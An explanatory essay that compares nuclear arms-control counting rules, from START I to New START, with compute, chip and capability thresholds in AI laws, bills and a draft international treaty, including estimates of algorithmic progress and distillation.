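The 2002 Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, or Moscow Treaty, limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads but had no counting rule, so each government used its own definition. The United States counted the warheads on its missiles, plus the bombs and cruise missiles stored at bomber bases. Russia left bomber weapons out. The United States could therefore lower its total by moving bomber weapons away from those bases. The analyst Hans Kristensen reported in 2010 that it had moved large numbers of them to central storage over the previous five years.

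New START returned to a common counting rule. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START Treaty*, Article III counts a missile's warheads as the number of reentry vehicles "emplaced" on it. Each missile had its own count, which its owner could change at any time. Each country declared its total, and the other checked it by inspecting missiles at random. The treaty limited each country to 1,550 warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, including non-deployed ones. It set no separate limits for particular kinds of missile.

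According to Pifer, the United States preferred this because the Navy was putting different numbers of warheads on different Tridents and planned to continue, so a fixed number per missile would have overcounted them. The Cold War was also over, and neither government felt much need to shape the other's forces.

Under New START the invented force counts as 1,860 warheads, 310 too many, although its 690 missiles are within the limit of 700. Its owner could scrap the Peacekeepers, which would reduce the count to 1,360 and the capacity to 3,120. Or it could put 310 of the Tridents' warheads in storage, which would reduce the count to the limit of 1,550 but leave the capacity at 3,670. Both would comply with the treaty, and storing warheads is quicker and cheaper.

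New START also had no equivalent of START I's ban on missiles with more than ten warheads. A Peacekeeper carrying eleven would have counted as eleven. The Air Force had retired the missile by then, so no such case arose, but the example shows how far the rules had moved from limiting what a single missile could carry.

The change in counting rules made New START's reductions look larger than they were. The US State Department's *Central Warhead and Delivery Vehicle Limits of the New START Treaty* put the new limit of 1,550 warheads 74 percent below START I's limit of 6,000, but START I counted attributed warheads, many of which did not exist. Compared with the about 2,200 warheads the United States had actually deployed in 2009, the cut was 30 percent. Kristensen recounted the American force of early 2010 under New START's rules and got about 1,650 warheads. By that count, the cut was 6 percent.

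The gap between his figure and the actual number deployed came from the way New START counted bombers.

### One warhead per bomber

Bombers were a problem for every treaty that counted warheads. START I deliberately undercounted their weapons. A bomber without long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as one warhead, though it might carry 16 or more bombs and short-range missiles. An American bomber with such cruise missiles counted as ten warheads but could carry up to 20, and a Soviet one counted as eight but could carry up to 16. These lower counts for bombers with cruise missiles applied to the first 150 American and first 180 Soviet ones, leaving up to 1,500 American and 1,440 Soviet weapons uncounted. Each additional bomber of this kind counted as the full number it could carry.

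The United States had pushed for the discount because its negotiators thought bombers were the weapons least likely to tempt anyone into a first strike, and wanted the rules to favor them over missiles. Bombers take hours to arrive, their crews can turn back, and they have to get past air defenses that no treaty limited. START II would have dropped the discount and counted each bomber as the number of weapons it was equipped to carry.

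New START counted every nuclear bomber as one warhead, for a different reason. Neither country normally kept nuclear weapons on its bombers, so an inspector counting the actual load would have found none. The negotiators needed some number and settled on one per bomber. Kristensen reports that American officials said they had wanted to count the real weapons, but that Russia would not allow inspections of the storage bunkers at its bomber bases. This did not satisfy him, because an arbitrary number could just as well have been ten or twelve, and neither would have needed an inspection.

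By his estimate, the rule left about 450 American warheads and 860 Russian ones uncounted. Ford calculated the most it could leave uncounted. The 60 American nuclear bombers of 2010 counted as 60 warheads but could carry 1,136, almost three quarters of the treaty limit. That was well above the number actually at the bases, and Ford did not think a large load of bomber weapons would do much harm. The Heritage Foundation's *An Independent Assessment of New START* objected that the new treaty had also dropped START I's maximum of 16 to 20 cruise missiles per bomber.

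Ten B-52s would bring the invented force up to the limit of 700. If each could carry 20 cruise missiles, START I would count the ten bombers as 100 warheads, START II as 200 and New START as 10. Because New START would leave 190 of the 200 cruise missiles uncounted, the owner could use that room for warheads on missiles that arrive in half an hour, much sooner than bombers. START I limited this kind of substitution by capping warheads on missiles separately at 4,900, while New START had only an overall warhead limit.

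## What AI thresholds count

A rule for AI can set a threshold for the number of chips a company has installed, the compute it uses in one training run, the number of parameters in the finished model, or the model's performance in tests. Most laws with a numerical threshold use training compute. Each of these measures has a rough counterpart in the missile treaties.

### Four quantities and their missile counterparts

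Installed chips are most like launchers. They are physical objects in large buildings, and they limit what their owner can do. Rules that count them usually add up the speed of all the chips in one place. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes an American executive order, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, that made cloud companies report any cluster that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second and had a network that could carry more than 100 gigabits a second. The network mattered because chips that train one model together must keep exchanging results. A bill in the 118th U.S. Congress (2023–2024) also used 10^20 and applied it to the "theoretical maximum computing capacity" of machines at one site. Under the bill, an idle data center would have counted the same as a busy one, just as an empty silo counted as full under START I.

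The comparison with launchers fails because the total arithmetic a cluster can do depends on how long it runs, while the number of warheads a missile can carry doesn't change with time. Chips that trained a model last month may also be used today to answer customers' questions.

Training compute is closer to START I's attributed warheads. The treaty counted every Trident II as eight warheads regardless of how many it carried, and a compute rule gives every model above the threshold the same legal status regardless of its abilities. Regulators accept compute as a substitute because ability is hard to inspect. But START I's number was meant to cap the missile's load, while training compute doesn't cap a model's ability, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of compute.

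The missile measure closest to parameter count is throw-weight, which START I used to set the minimum number of warheads counted for most new missile types. Both describe the size of the finished object. A missile cannot deliver more than its throw-weight, however well it is designed, but a small model trained on more data can outperform a larger one.

Capability tests come closest to measuring what people fear, as New START did by counting the warheads actually loaded on each missile. An inspector who sees four reentry vehicles on a missile knows there isn't a fifth, but a model that fails a task in testing might succeed with better instructions or more inference compute. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want governments to be able to halt large training runs, and they reject tests as the main trigger because a test can only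 look for dangers somebody has already thought of. Compute also has the advantage that a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would still use tests to adjust the compute threshold. An expert panel could lower it if a new model matched an older one's scores with less compute. START I also used tests to set the number of warheads counted for a new missile type, but that number was normally set only once, and an AI threshold would need to be revised repeatedly.

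### Working out the compute of a training run

A developer can estimate training compute in advance with a simple formula:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, on average a little less than a word in English. For each token, the network multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter. Training then works backward through the network to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about four more per parameter.

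Suppose a model has 200 billion parameters and trains on 20 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than twice the European threshold of 10^25 and less than a quarter of the 10^26 threshold in American state laws. To reach 10^26 with the same number of parameters, the developer would need about 83 trillion tokens.

The formula is an approximation. It leaves out the operations that compare tokens with one another, which matter more when the model reads long texts. It also fits reinforcement learning less well, because the model has to generate answers before it can learn from them. Generating them adds about two operations per parameter for every token, including the tokens in answers the developer discards.

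Counting every operation equally also ignores the precision of the numbers. Many AI chips can perform about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so two developers could use the same chips for the same number of days and report totals that differ by a factor of two. The American definitions at least cover "integer or floating-point" operations, so a developer can't avoid them by switching to whole numbers.

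### Why the number of parameters misleads

The formula shows one weakness of counting parameters. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes the same compute as training the one with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. A limit on parameters alone would count the first as half the size of the second, and a developer who reached the limit could still use more compute by training on more tokens.

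Many recent models make the problem worse because they use only some of their parameters for each token. In a "mixture of experts" model, some layers consist of many separate blocks, and a small component selects a few of them to process each token. The model therefore has both a total parameter count and an active one, and the compute formula requires the active count.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters but activates about 37 billion for each token. Its base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. With the active parameters, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold. With all the parameters, it gives 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is six times the threshold but overstates the training compute by a factor of eighteen. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher,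 Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts R1's training compute at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the lower result.

They estimate that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took slightly more computation to train than R1, about 5 × 10^24 operations, even though it is much smaller. It has about 117 billion parameters, roughly a sixth of R1's total, and activates about 5 billion of them, roughly a seventh of R1's active number.

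One practical advantage of parameters is that anyone with a copy of the model can count them exactly, whereas the file doesn't show how much compute was used in training. The negotiators of SALT I counted launchers for much the same reason.

### Thresholds in force

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model above it has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risks. Its developer must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents, in addition to meeting the duties that apply to all general-purpose models.

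A developer can contest the presumption. Under Article 52, it must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the line or learning that it will. With the notice, it can submit arguments that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. The Commission decides whether to accept them. It can also designate a model that falls below 10^25, based on criteria that include parameters, training data, test results and the number of users. START I was much more rigid, and the United States could not have a half-loaded Trident II counted as four warheads by declaring the smaller load.

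The Commission can also change the threshold under Article 51(3). Al Ramiah and colleagues count this as a strength because the change doesn't need a full vote of the European Parliament. Ansari points out that the Act has no formula for when or how far to move the threshold, and cites Erben and colleagues' recommendation to raise it to 10^26 and review it regularly.

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. By Ansari's figures, the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, or grown tenfold in about 20 months, so a government that wants to regulate only the few most advanced developers has to keep raising its threshold. But if developers also learn to reach a given ability with less compute, a government that wants to cover every model above a certain level of danger has to keep lowering its threshold.

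In the United States, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 operations to define a frontier model. According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, these laws use revenue only to define a "large" frontier developer. California sets that threshold at $500 million a year. Every developer above 10^26 must publish some information about its models and report serious safety incidents, but only large ones must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

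The revenue test is meant to spare small companies the paperwork. It has no counterpart in the missile treaties, which counted a missile the same way regardless of its owner's wealth. The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft, would have gone further. FPF notes that it excluded any developer with revenue of $50 million or less from the definition of frontier developer. A well-funded laboratory with no revenue could then train a model of any size without being covered.

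### Federal bills in December 2026

Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI by early December 2026, but it had three serious proposals. They take different approaches, and only one relies mainly on a compute threshold.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 will affect AI rules well beyond the state. The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) supports this, because it defines a frontier model much as California does. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification. A developer therefore could not stay under the limit by stopping pre-training at 9 × 10^25 operations and then adding 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning.

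Above that line, the July text sorts developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years:

- A large frontier developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish a safety framework and pay for an independent audit every year.
- A very large one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. A licensed outside organization must also assess whether its safety measures are adequate.

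The framework must name the capability levels at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The developer must test its models against those levels. Compute determines which models get tested, and the tests are supposed to determine what happens next. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a wider consensus on this approach, with developers writing and publishing safety frameworks. Because the compute threshold only selects models for testing, it can acceptably include some harmless ones, but a dangerous model below it would still go untested.

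The July text handles changes to the threshold badly. A new Commerce Department under secretary for AI security would review the number at least every two years, taking into account improvements in algorithms, but could only raise it. If better algorithms made models dangerous at 10^25, the under secretary could not lower the threshold to cover them. At the growth rate Ansari gives, leading training runs would also become sixteen times larger between reviews. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an earlier bill with the same threshold of 10^26 and an even slower procedure for changing it. The secretary of energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if both houses of Congress approved it.

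The July bill also aimed to replace differing state rules with national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan, one of the original cosponsors, has since proposed a revised version that leaves stronger state laws in place. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call it less prescriptive than the two newer proposals because it sets no binding federal safety standards. All three would let the government block dangerous models.

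Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. It would require companies to get a license before releasing an advanced model. This is stricter than a threshold that triggers reporting duties, because the government can refuse a license. But it is not a cap, because the government could approve a model of any size.

A license required only for release does not apply to a model that stays inside the company, just as New START's limit on deployed warheads did not count those in storage. But a stored warhead does nothing until somebody mounts it on a missile, while an unreleased model can write code, carry out research and help build its successor.

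The SAFE AI Act would cover this case by placing government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally, as well as before release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could stop the release of one that seemed too dangerous. Targeted News Service reported that the bill's three sponsors published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws in her office's statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Hashim and colleagues rate the bill the strongest of the three proposals, but note that most of its provisions would take 18 months to start.

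### Limits on speed

According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would also let the government's AI testing center require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. A bound on the rate of growth would limit how quickly capabilities grow, but not the level they could eventually reach. A bound on inputs could work as an ordinary cap, for example on the compute used in each training run.

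Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a simpler speed limit in his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A company that has built a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei does not want a general pause, and the waiting period by itself would still allow four to six such steps a year.

Days are much easier to count than operations or abilities. Deciding when the waiting period starts is harder, because somebody has to judge whether a new model is "much stronger" than the last. A company that improved its model in many small steps might never trigger the wait, unless the rule compared each version with the one that last triggered it. SALT II and the later treaties offer little guidance on this, because they limited how many weapons a country could have, and their deadlines mostly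 governed how soon it had to make reductions.

### What a cluster can do in a year

Thresholds on single training runs do not limit the chips a company can own. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of an Nvidia H100 working with 16-bit numbers. Chips spend part of any training run waiting for data, so assume the company gets 40 percent of that speed.

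100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second

At this rate, the cluster reaches 10^26 operations in 29 days. In a year it can perform about 1.3 × 10^27, roughly thirteen times the threshold in the American state laws.

The gap was much smaller for the hypothetical force of 690 missiles described earlier. It carried New START's limit of 1,550 warheads and had room for 2.4 times as many. That ratio would also have stayed the same from year to year, whereas the cluster could have done twenty-five times the threshold amount of computation after two years.

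Not all of this is useful reserve capacity. A real company spends much of its computing on experiments and on answering customers, and it would lose money by stopping. Twelve models trained with 10^26 operations each are also not equivalent to one trained with 1.2 × 10^27. But the company could move its chips between jobs without buying anything. It could complete a dozen training runs a year that each stopped just short of 10^26 operations, and none of the resulting models would count as a frontier model in California.

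A rule on installed chips would cover this company more easily. Its cluster has a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations a second, exactly the threshold in the 2023 executive order, so one more chip would have put it over if its network was fast enough. But the order only required a report. Limiting what the cluster does would require a cap on chips, their use, or both.

### A draft treaty that limits runs and chips

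No AI law in force in the United States or the European Union caps training compute. A bill from September 2026 would permanently prohibit artificial superintelligence and create a federal department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Superintelligence usually means AI much better than humans at every intellectual task, so banning it would cap ability. To enforce that cap before such a system exists, a government needs something it can measure earlier.

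In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted an international agreement that bases its limits on training compute. The United States and China would lead it, and other countries would join. The agreement would cap new training runs at 10^24 FLOP and make any larger run illegal. Runs between a lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP and the cap would need approval and monitoring, while smaller runs would need neither.

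The cap is far below current practice. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute, and the largest training runs of 2025 took more than a hundred times as much. Scher and colleagues argue for a low cap because, they say, nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and setting the cap too high could be catastrophic. They also expect models trained at the cap to improve as algorithms do. Countries could change both thresholds later.

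Neither side had to give up an existing missile to meet Vance's limit of ten warheads in SALT II. Today's AI, by contrast, already exceeds the draft treaty's threshold, but the treaty would let people keep using existing systems. An equivalent SALT II would have permitted only single-warhead missiles from then on and left the existing SS-18s in their silos.

The draft also bans groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A comparison with the 100,000-chip cluster, again at 40 percent use, explains why the number is so low:

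| Total training compute | 16 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (approval needed above this) | 18 days | 4 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP (banned above this) | 5 years | 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU threshold) | 50 years | 3 days |
| 10^26 FLOP (California and New York) | 500 years | 29 days |

An owner with 16 chips could pass the lower threshold in under three weeks without anyone noticing, but would need about five years to reach the cap. A cap on training runs alone would be very hard to enforce, because a run can be over in an afternoon. Chips last for years, only a few companies make the advanced ones, and a large project needs thousands. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to find the existing chips, track new ones from the factory and watch how the monitored facilities use them.

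New START also limited both warheads and the launchers that could carry them, whereas the draft treaty's chip rule mainly restricts where chips can be. The large cluster could still pass the cap in seven hours inside a monitored facility, so enforcing the cap there depends on monitoring. The risk outside monitored facilities is that somebody links many small groups of chips. Ten groups of 16 could reach the cap in six months if they worked together as efficiently as a single cluster, which would be difficult over ordinary internet connections.

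Even perfect control of chips would not stop AI capabilities from advancing, since researchers could find ways to train better models with the compute that remained legal. The draft therefore also restricts research on AI algorithms, along with research that would make the agreement harder to verify. SALT II's ban on lighter reentry vehicles was a narrower rule of this kind, but a country had to build a lighter vehicle and test it in flight before relying on it, and the other side could watch those tests, whereas a researcher can work out a better training method on a few chips or on paper.

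## How much capability a unit of training compute buys

The number of nuclear warheads is a fairly direct measure of the harm that arms control treaties try to limit, because each warhead can destroy roughly one target. Training compute, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP), is a much less direct measure of harm, because developers keep finding methods and data that get more capability out of the same number of operations. A fixed cap on training compute therefore tends to allow more capable models over time. Estimates of this gain in efficiency range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year.

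### Scaling laws

Compute thresholds depend on scaling laws, the regular relationships that researchers have found between a model's training compute and its performance. A language model learns by predicting the next token, and its average error is its "loss". If developers keep their methods the same and add compute, the loss falls along a smooth curve:

loss ≈ E + A / C^b

C is the training compute, E is the loss that no amount of training removes, and researchers estimate A and b from experiments. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured b of 0.093 for small language models. At that value, ten times the compute cuts the removable part of the loss by about 19 percent, and each further 19 percent cut in what remains takes another tenfold increase in compute.

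Models with lower loss usually do better on tests of ability. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. Ten times the compute multiplied a model's odds of answering correctly by about 2.2. A model that got half the questions right would get about 69 percent right with ten times the compute, and about 83 percent with a hundred times.

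Many models get far more or less capability from a unit of training compute than the average. Compute explained 32 percent of the differences in score among all 809 models. For the best-scoring ones, it accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance, and the top model at the end of the period had used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the top model at the start. Even after allowing for who made them and when, major developers' models near the top of the range got 41 times as much out of their compute as those near the bottom. So although compute is a good guide to which models are the strongest of their time, it doesn't reliably show what a smaller model can do.

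### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is the improvement in what a developer can get from a given amount of compute. It includes better training data, so the name is a little misleading. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes measuring it either by the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed ability or by the rise in ability for a fixed amount of compute. Most published estimates use the first method.

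The simplest method is to choose a test score, find the model that reached it with the least compute at each date, and draw a line through the points. Mertens and colleagues did this for a score of 15 percent on MMLU-Pro, adjusted so that guessing earns zero. Among major developers, the compute needed fell 50-fold in about two years, from roughly 10^23 FLOP to less than 3 × 10^21, or about sevenfold a year. When they included small developers, the fall was close to 8,000-fold.

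Lines like this are often fitted to only a few models, and the results can be absurd. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with about a fifth of the compute. At that pace, the compute needed for the same performance would fall 244-million-fold in a year.

The highest serious estimate, also based on fitted lines, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote it and is the lead author of the draft treaty that would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP. Using models from 2023 to 2025, Scher found that the training compute needed to reach a given ability level fell by a median of 16-fold a year across levels, or about 60-fold with the levels weighted by judgment. Scher forecast a 20-fold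 fall for the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

A second method fits one statistical model to the compute, date and performance of many AI models. The best-known result comes from Epoch AI's 2024 paper *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which covers 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a roughly threefold fall each year. The calculation assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. One of its researchers now calls this assumption clearly false and accepts that the true rate might be much slower.

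Experiments avoid some of these problems but use tiny models. Dwarkesh's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, describes models trained with up to 10^19 FLOP on combinations of public training recipes and public data collections, one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Over the whole period, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. When the two were measured together, efficiency rose 1.57-fold a year.

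Gundlach and colleagues also trained small models to compare the transformer, the design behind most current language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one, so its advantage grew with the size of the run. Extrapolating to the larger budgets of 2023, they estimated that compute efficiency had improved 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that gain came from the transformer and a better balance between parameters and data.

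| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh, 2026 | Experiments on small models, public methods and data, 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Small experiments extrapolated to large runs, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Statistical model of pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3-fold |
| Mertens and colleagues, 2026 | Major developers' smallest models at one low score, 2023–2025 | About 7-fold |
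| Epoch AI, 2026 | Best guess for all training, including post-training | 10-fold (80 percent interval 2 to 50) |
| MIRI, 2025 | Fitted lines, including post-training, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the spread comes from what each figure includes. The three lowest leave out most of the gains from post-training, which have been large since 2024. The higher ones include some of those gains, along with gains from small models learning from bigger ones. Developers also tune models for well-known tests, which makes progress look faster than it is.

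How much compute an improvement saves also depends on the size of the training run. The September 2026 experiments stopped at 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of the threshold in California's law, and some improvements help only in much larger runs. Several important inventions of the period made very large runs possible but saved little compute in small ones. Gundlach and colleagues tried to correct for size, but Epoch AI objects that this required extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude.

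They also found that the rate depends on the baseline. In one calculation, a series of ever-larger modern models improves by 63 percent a year compared with LSTMs but not at all compared with ordinary transformers.

A regulator could reasonably plan for the training compute needed to reach a given capability to fall several-fold a year, but writing a single rate into law would be hard to justify.

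### What a fixed cap would allow

Suppose efficiency triples every year and a government caps training runs at 10^26 FLOP. After two years, a run at the cap produces a model that would have taken 9 × 10^26 FLOP at the start, so the government would have to lower the cap to about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to keep the strongest permitted model at its original level. The number of chips needed to train a given model falls in the same proportion. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) applies the same rate to a model that needed 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 and finds that about 1,000 would have been enough in 2024.

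Other rates from the estimates above give very different results:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What a 10^26 run is worth after two years | Cap needed by then to stand still | Time until a 10^24 run matches today's 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | 2.5 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^25 | 10 years |
| 3-fold | 9 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 10^28 | 10^24 | 2 years |
| 20-fold | 4 × 10^28 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 1.5 years |

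The last column applies to the cap in Scher's draft treaty.

The table assumes that methods would improve as fast under a cap as without one, which is doubtful. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used in the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year. Combined with a threefold gain in efficiency, that growth is equivalent to a fifteenfold increase in compute each year. A cap would stop the growth in compute directly and might also slow the gains in efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which new algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to use them. In that case, if compute stopped growing, capability would eventually stop growing too. But the paper also notes that researchers limited to small runs might get steadily better at them, as academic laboratories already do.

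In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 model versions to estimate close to the best score attainable with a given amount of pre-training, and checked the estimates against later releases. The estimates held on four of six tests, with errors below 2 percent, but the score attainable in mathematical reasoning kept rising for the same amount of pre-training. A cap on training compute would therefore become less restrictive faster for some skills than for others, and the skills a government worries about might be among the faster ones.

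### Cheaper to train and cheaper to use

The best-publicized figure for falling AI costs measures the price of running models, not how much capability a unit of training compute buys. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price of running a model to reach a given score on five tests fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, reaching 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, perhaps because the company that got there can charge extra until competitors catch up.

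Cheaper chips and thinner profit margins lower this price without any change in training. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to remove both effects and finds that better algorithms cut the price about threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a range of 1.5 to 6.8 for that component. The threefold estimate is close to the one for pre-training, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns that such estimates measure different things, so their agreement shouldn't be reassuring.

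The cost of training a model and the cost of running it can move in opposite directions. A developer can "overtrain" a small model, giving it far more data than would be efficient if training were the only expense. By one estimate, ten to a hundred times more training compute makes each answer about ten times cheaper. A company that does this moves closer to a cap on training compute while its prices fall, so a 13-fold drop in price doesn't mean the cap has become 13 times looser.

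### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The student learns from worked answers and needs much less training to reach a similar level. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the training compute. Tallies of the student's compute usually leave out the teacher's.

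Distillation can take very little compute. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill DeepSeek-R1. By the usual formula, training a student with 32 billion parameters on that many tokens takes 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^9), or about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, on top of the student's original pre-training. Training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A student of that size scored 62 percent on GPQA Diamond, compared with R1's 72 percent. Scher's draft treaty would require approval only for training runs above 10^22 FLOP, so this distillation run would not need approval by size alone.

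Distillation has limits. A student with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 34 percent. Distilled models also tend to do better on popular tests than on other work, and Epoch AI doubts that a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities. Distillation also can't take a student far beyond the best teacher available. If a cap had applied to every developer from the start, there would be no larger models to distill. A cap introduced now would leave existing models that exceed it, and developers could distill those unless the rules prevented it.

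In 2026, a political dispute arose over how much Chinese companies depend on distillation. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models. A White House memorandum of 23 April argued that models made this way only "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks". *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) replied the next day that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer always was, citing the cybersecurity skills of the Chinese model GLM 5.1 as a counterexample.

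Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that distillation is more ordinary than the accusations imply, since much of the everyday work of improving any model now consists of making and using synthetic data. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude, enough to help its post-training considerably. Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation makes a tenfold compute disadvantage several times smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

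For a compute threshold, the dispute is mainly about why some models do so well with little compute. If Chinese developers have better methods, their models needed less compute. If they learned from American models, part of the compute behind their models' abilities is counted in the American models' totals. In both cases, a regulator who looks only at a Chinese model's own training run would underestimate its capability. The same is true for other developers that publish their models' weights, whose best models have trailed the leading closed ones by about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI.

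### Warheads improved too

Warheads improved even while their number stayed the same, as when the W87 replaced the W62 on the Minuteman III, so the contrast with missiles is weaker than it would be if all warheads were equally effective. Accuracy matters even more than yield. A standard measure of a warhead's power against hardened targets is its yield to the power of two thirds, divided by the square of its typical miss distance. Switching to the W87 raised the yield from 170 to 310 kilotons, which increases this measure by about half, while halving the miss distance quadruples it.

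The clearest case is a new fuze for the W76, a warhead on American submarines. A warhead that flies slightly too far would otherwise hit the ground beyond its target, but the new fuze can set it off while it is still above the target and close enough to destroy it. Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol (2017), in *How US nuclear force modernization is undermining strategic stability*, estimated that such improvements had roughly tripled the killing power of the existing American missile force. The Federation of American Scientists' *Warhead "Super-Fuze" Increases Targeting Capability Of US SSBN Force* reports that the share of American submarine warheads able to destroy hardened targets rose from about 20 percent to 100 percent in the decade to 2017.

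Physics Today's *Did a warhead's refurbishment enhance its military capabilities?* cites a Defense Department budget document that describes the fuze as having "an efficient hard target kill capability", although the government had presented the program as maintenance. Each of these warheads counted as one under New START both before and after the refurbishment.

So the number of warheads was also an imperfect proxy, and Russian planners had reason to think that the same 1,550 American warheads had become more dangerous. The difference from AI is therefore more one of degree than of kind. The tripling took about a decade, whereas AI efficiency triples in a year or less, according to mid-range estimates. Tripling every year for ten years would bring a 59,000-fold gain.

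Those two numbers are in different units, however. Killing power is a measure of damage, but a scaling law is needed to convert effective compute into capability. On the MMLU-Pro figures, nine times the compute raises a model's score from 50 percent to about 68 percent. How much more harm a model could do with that improvement is unknown, and probably varies a great deal between kinds of harm.

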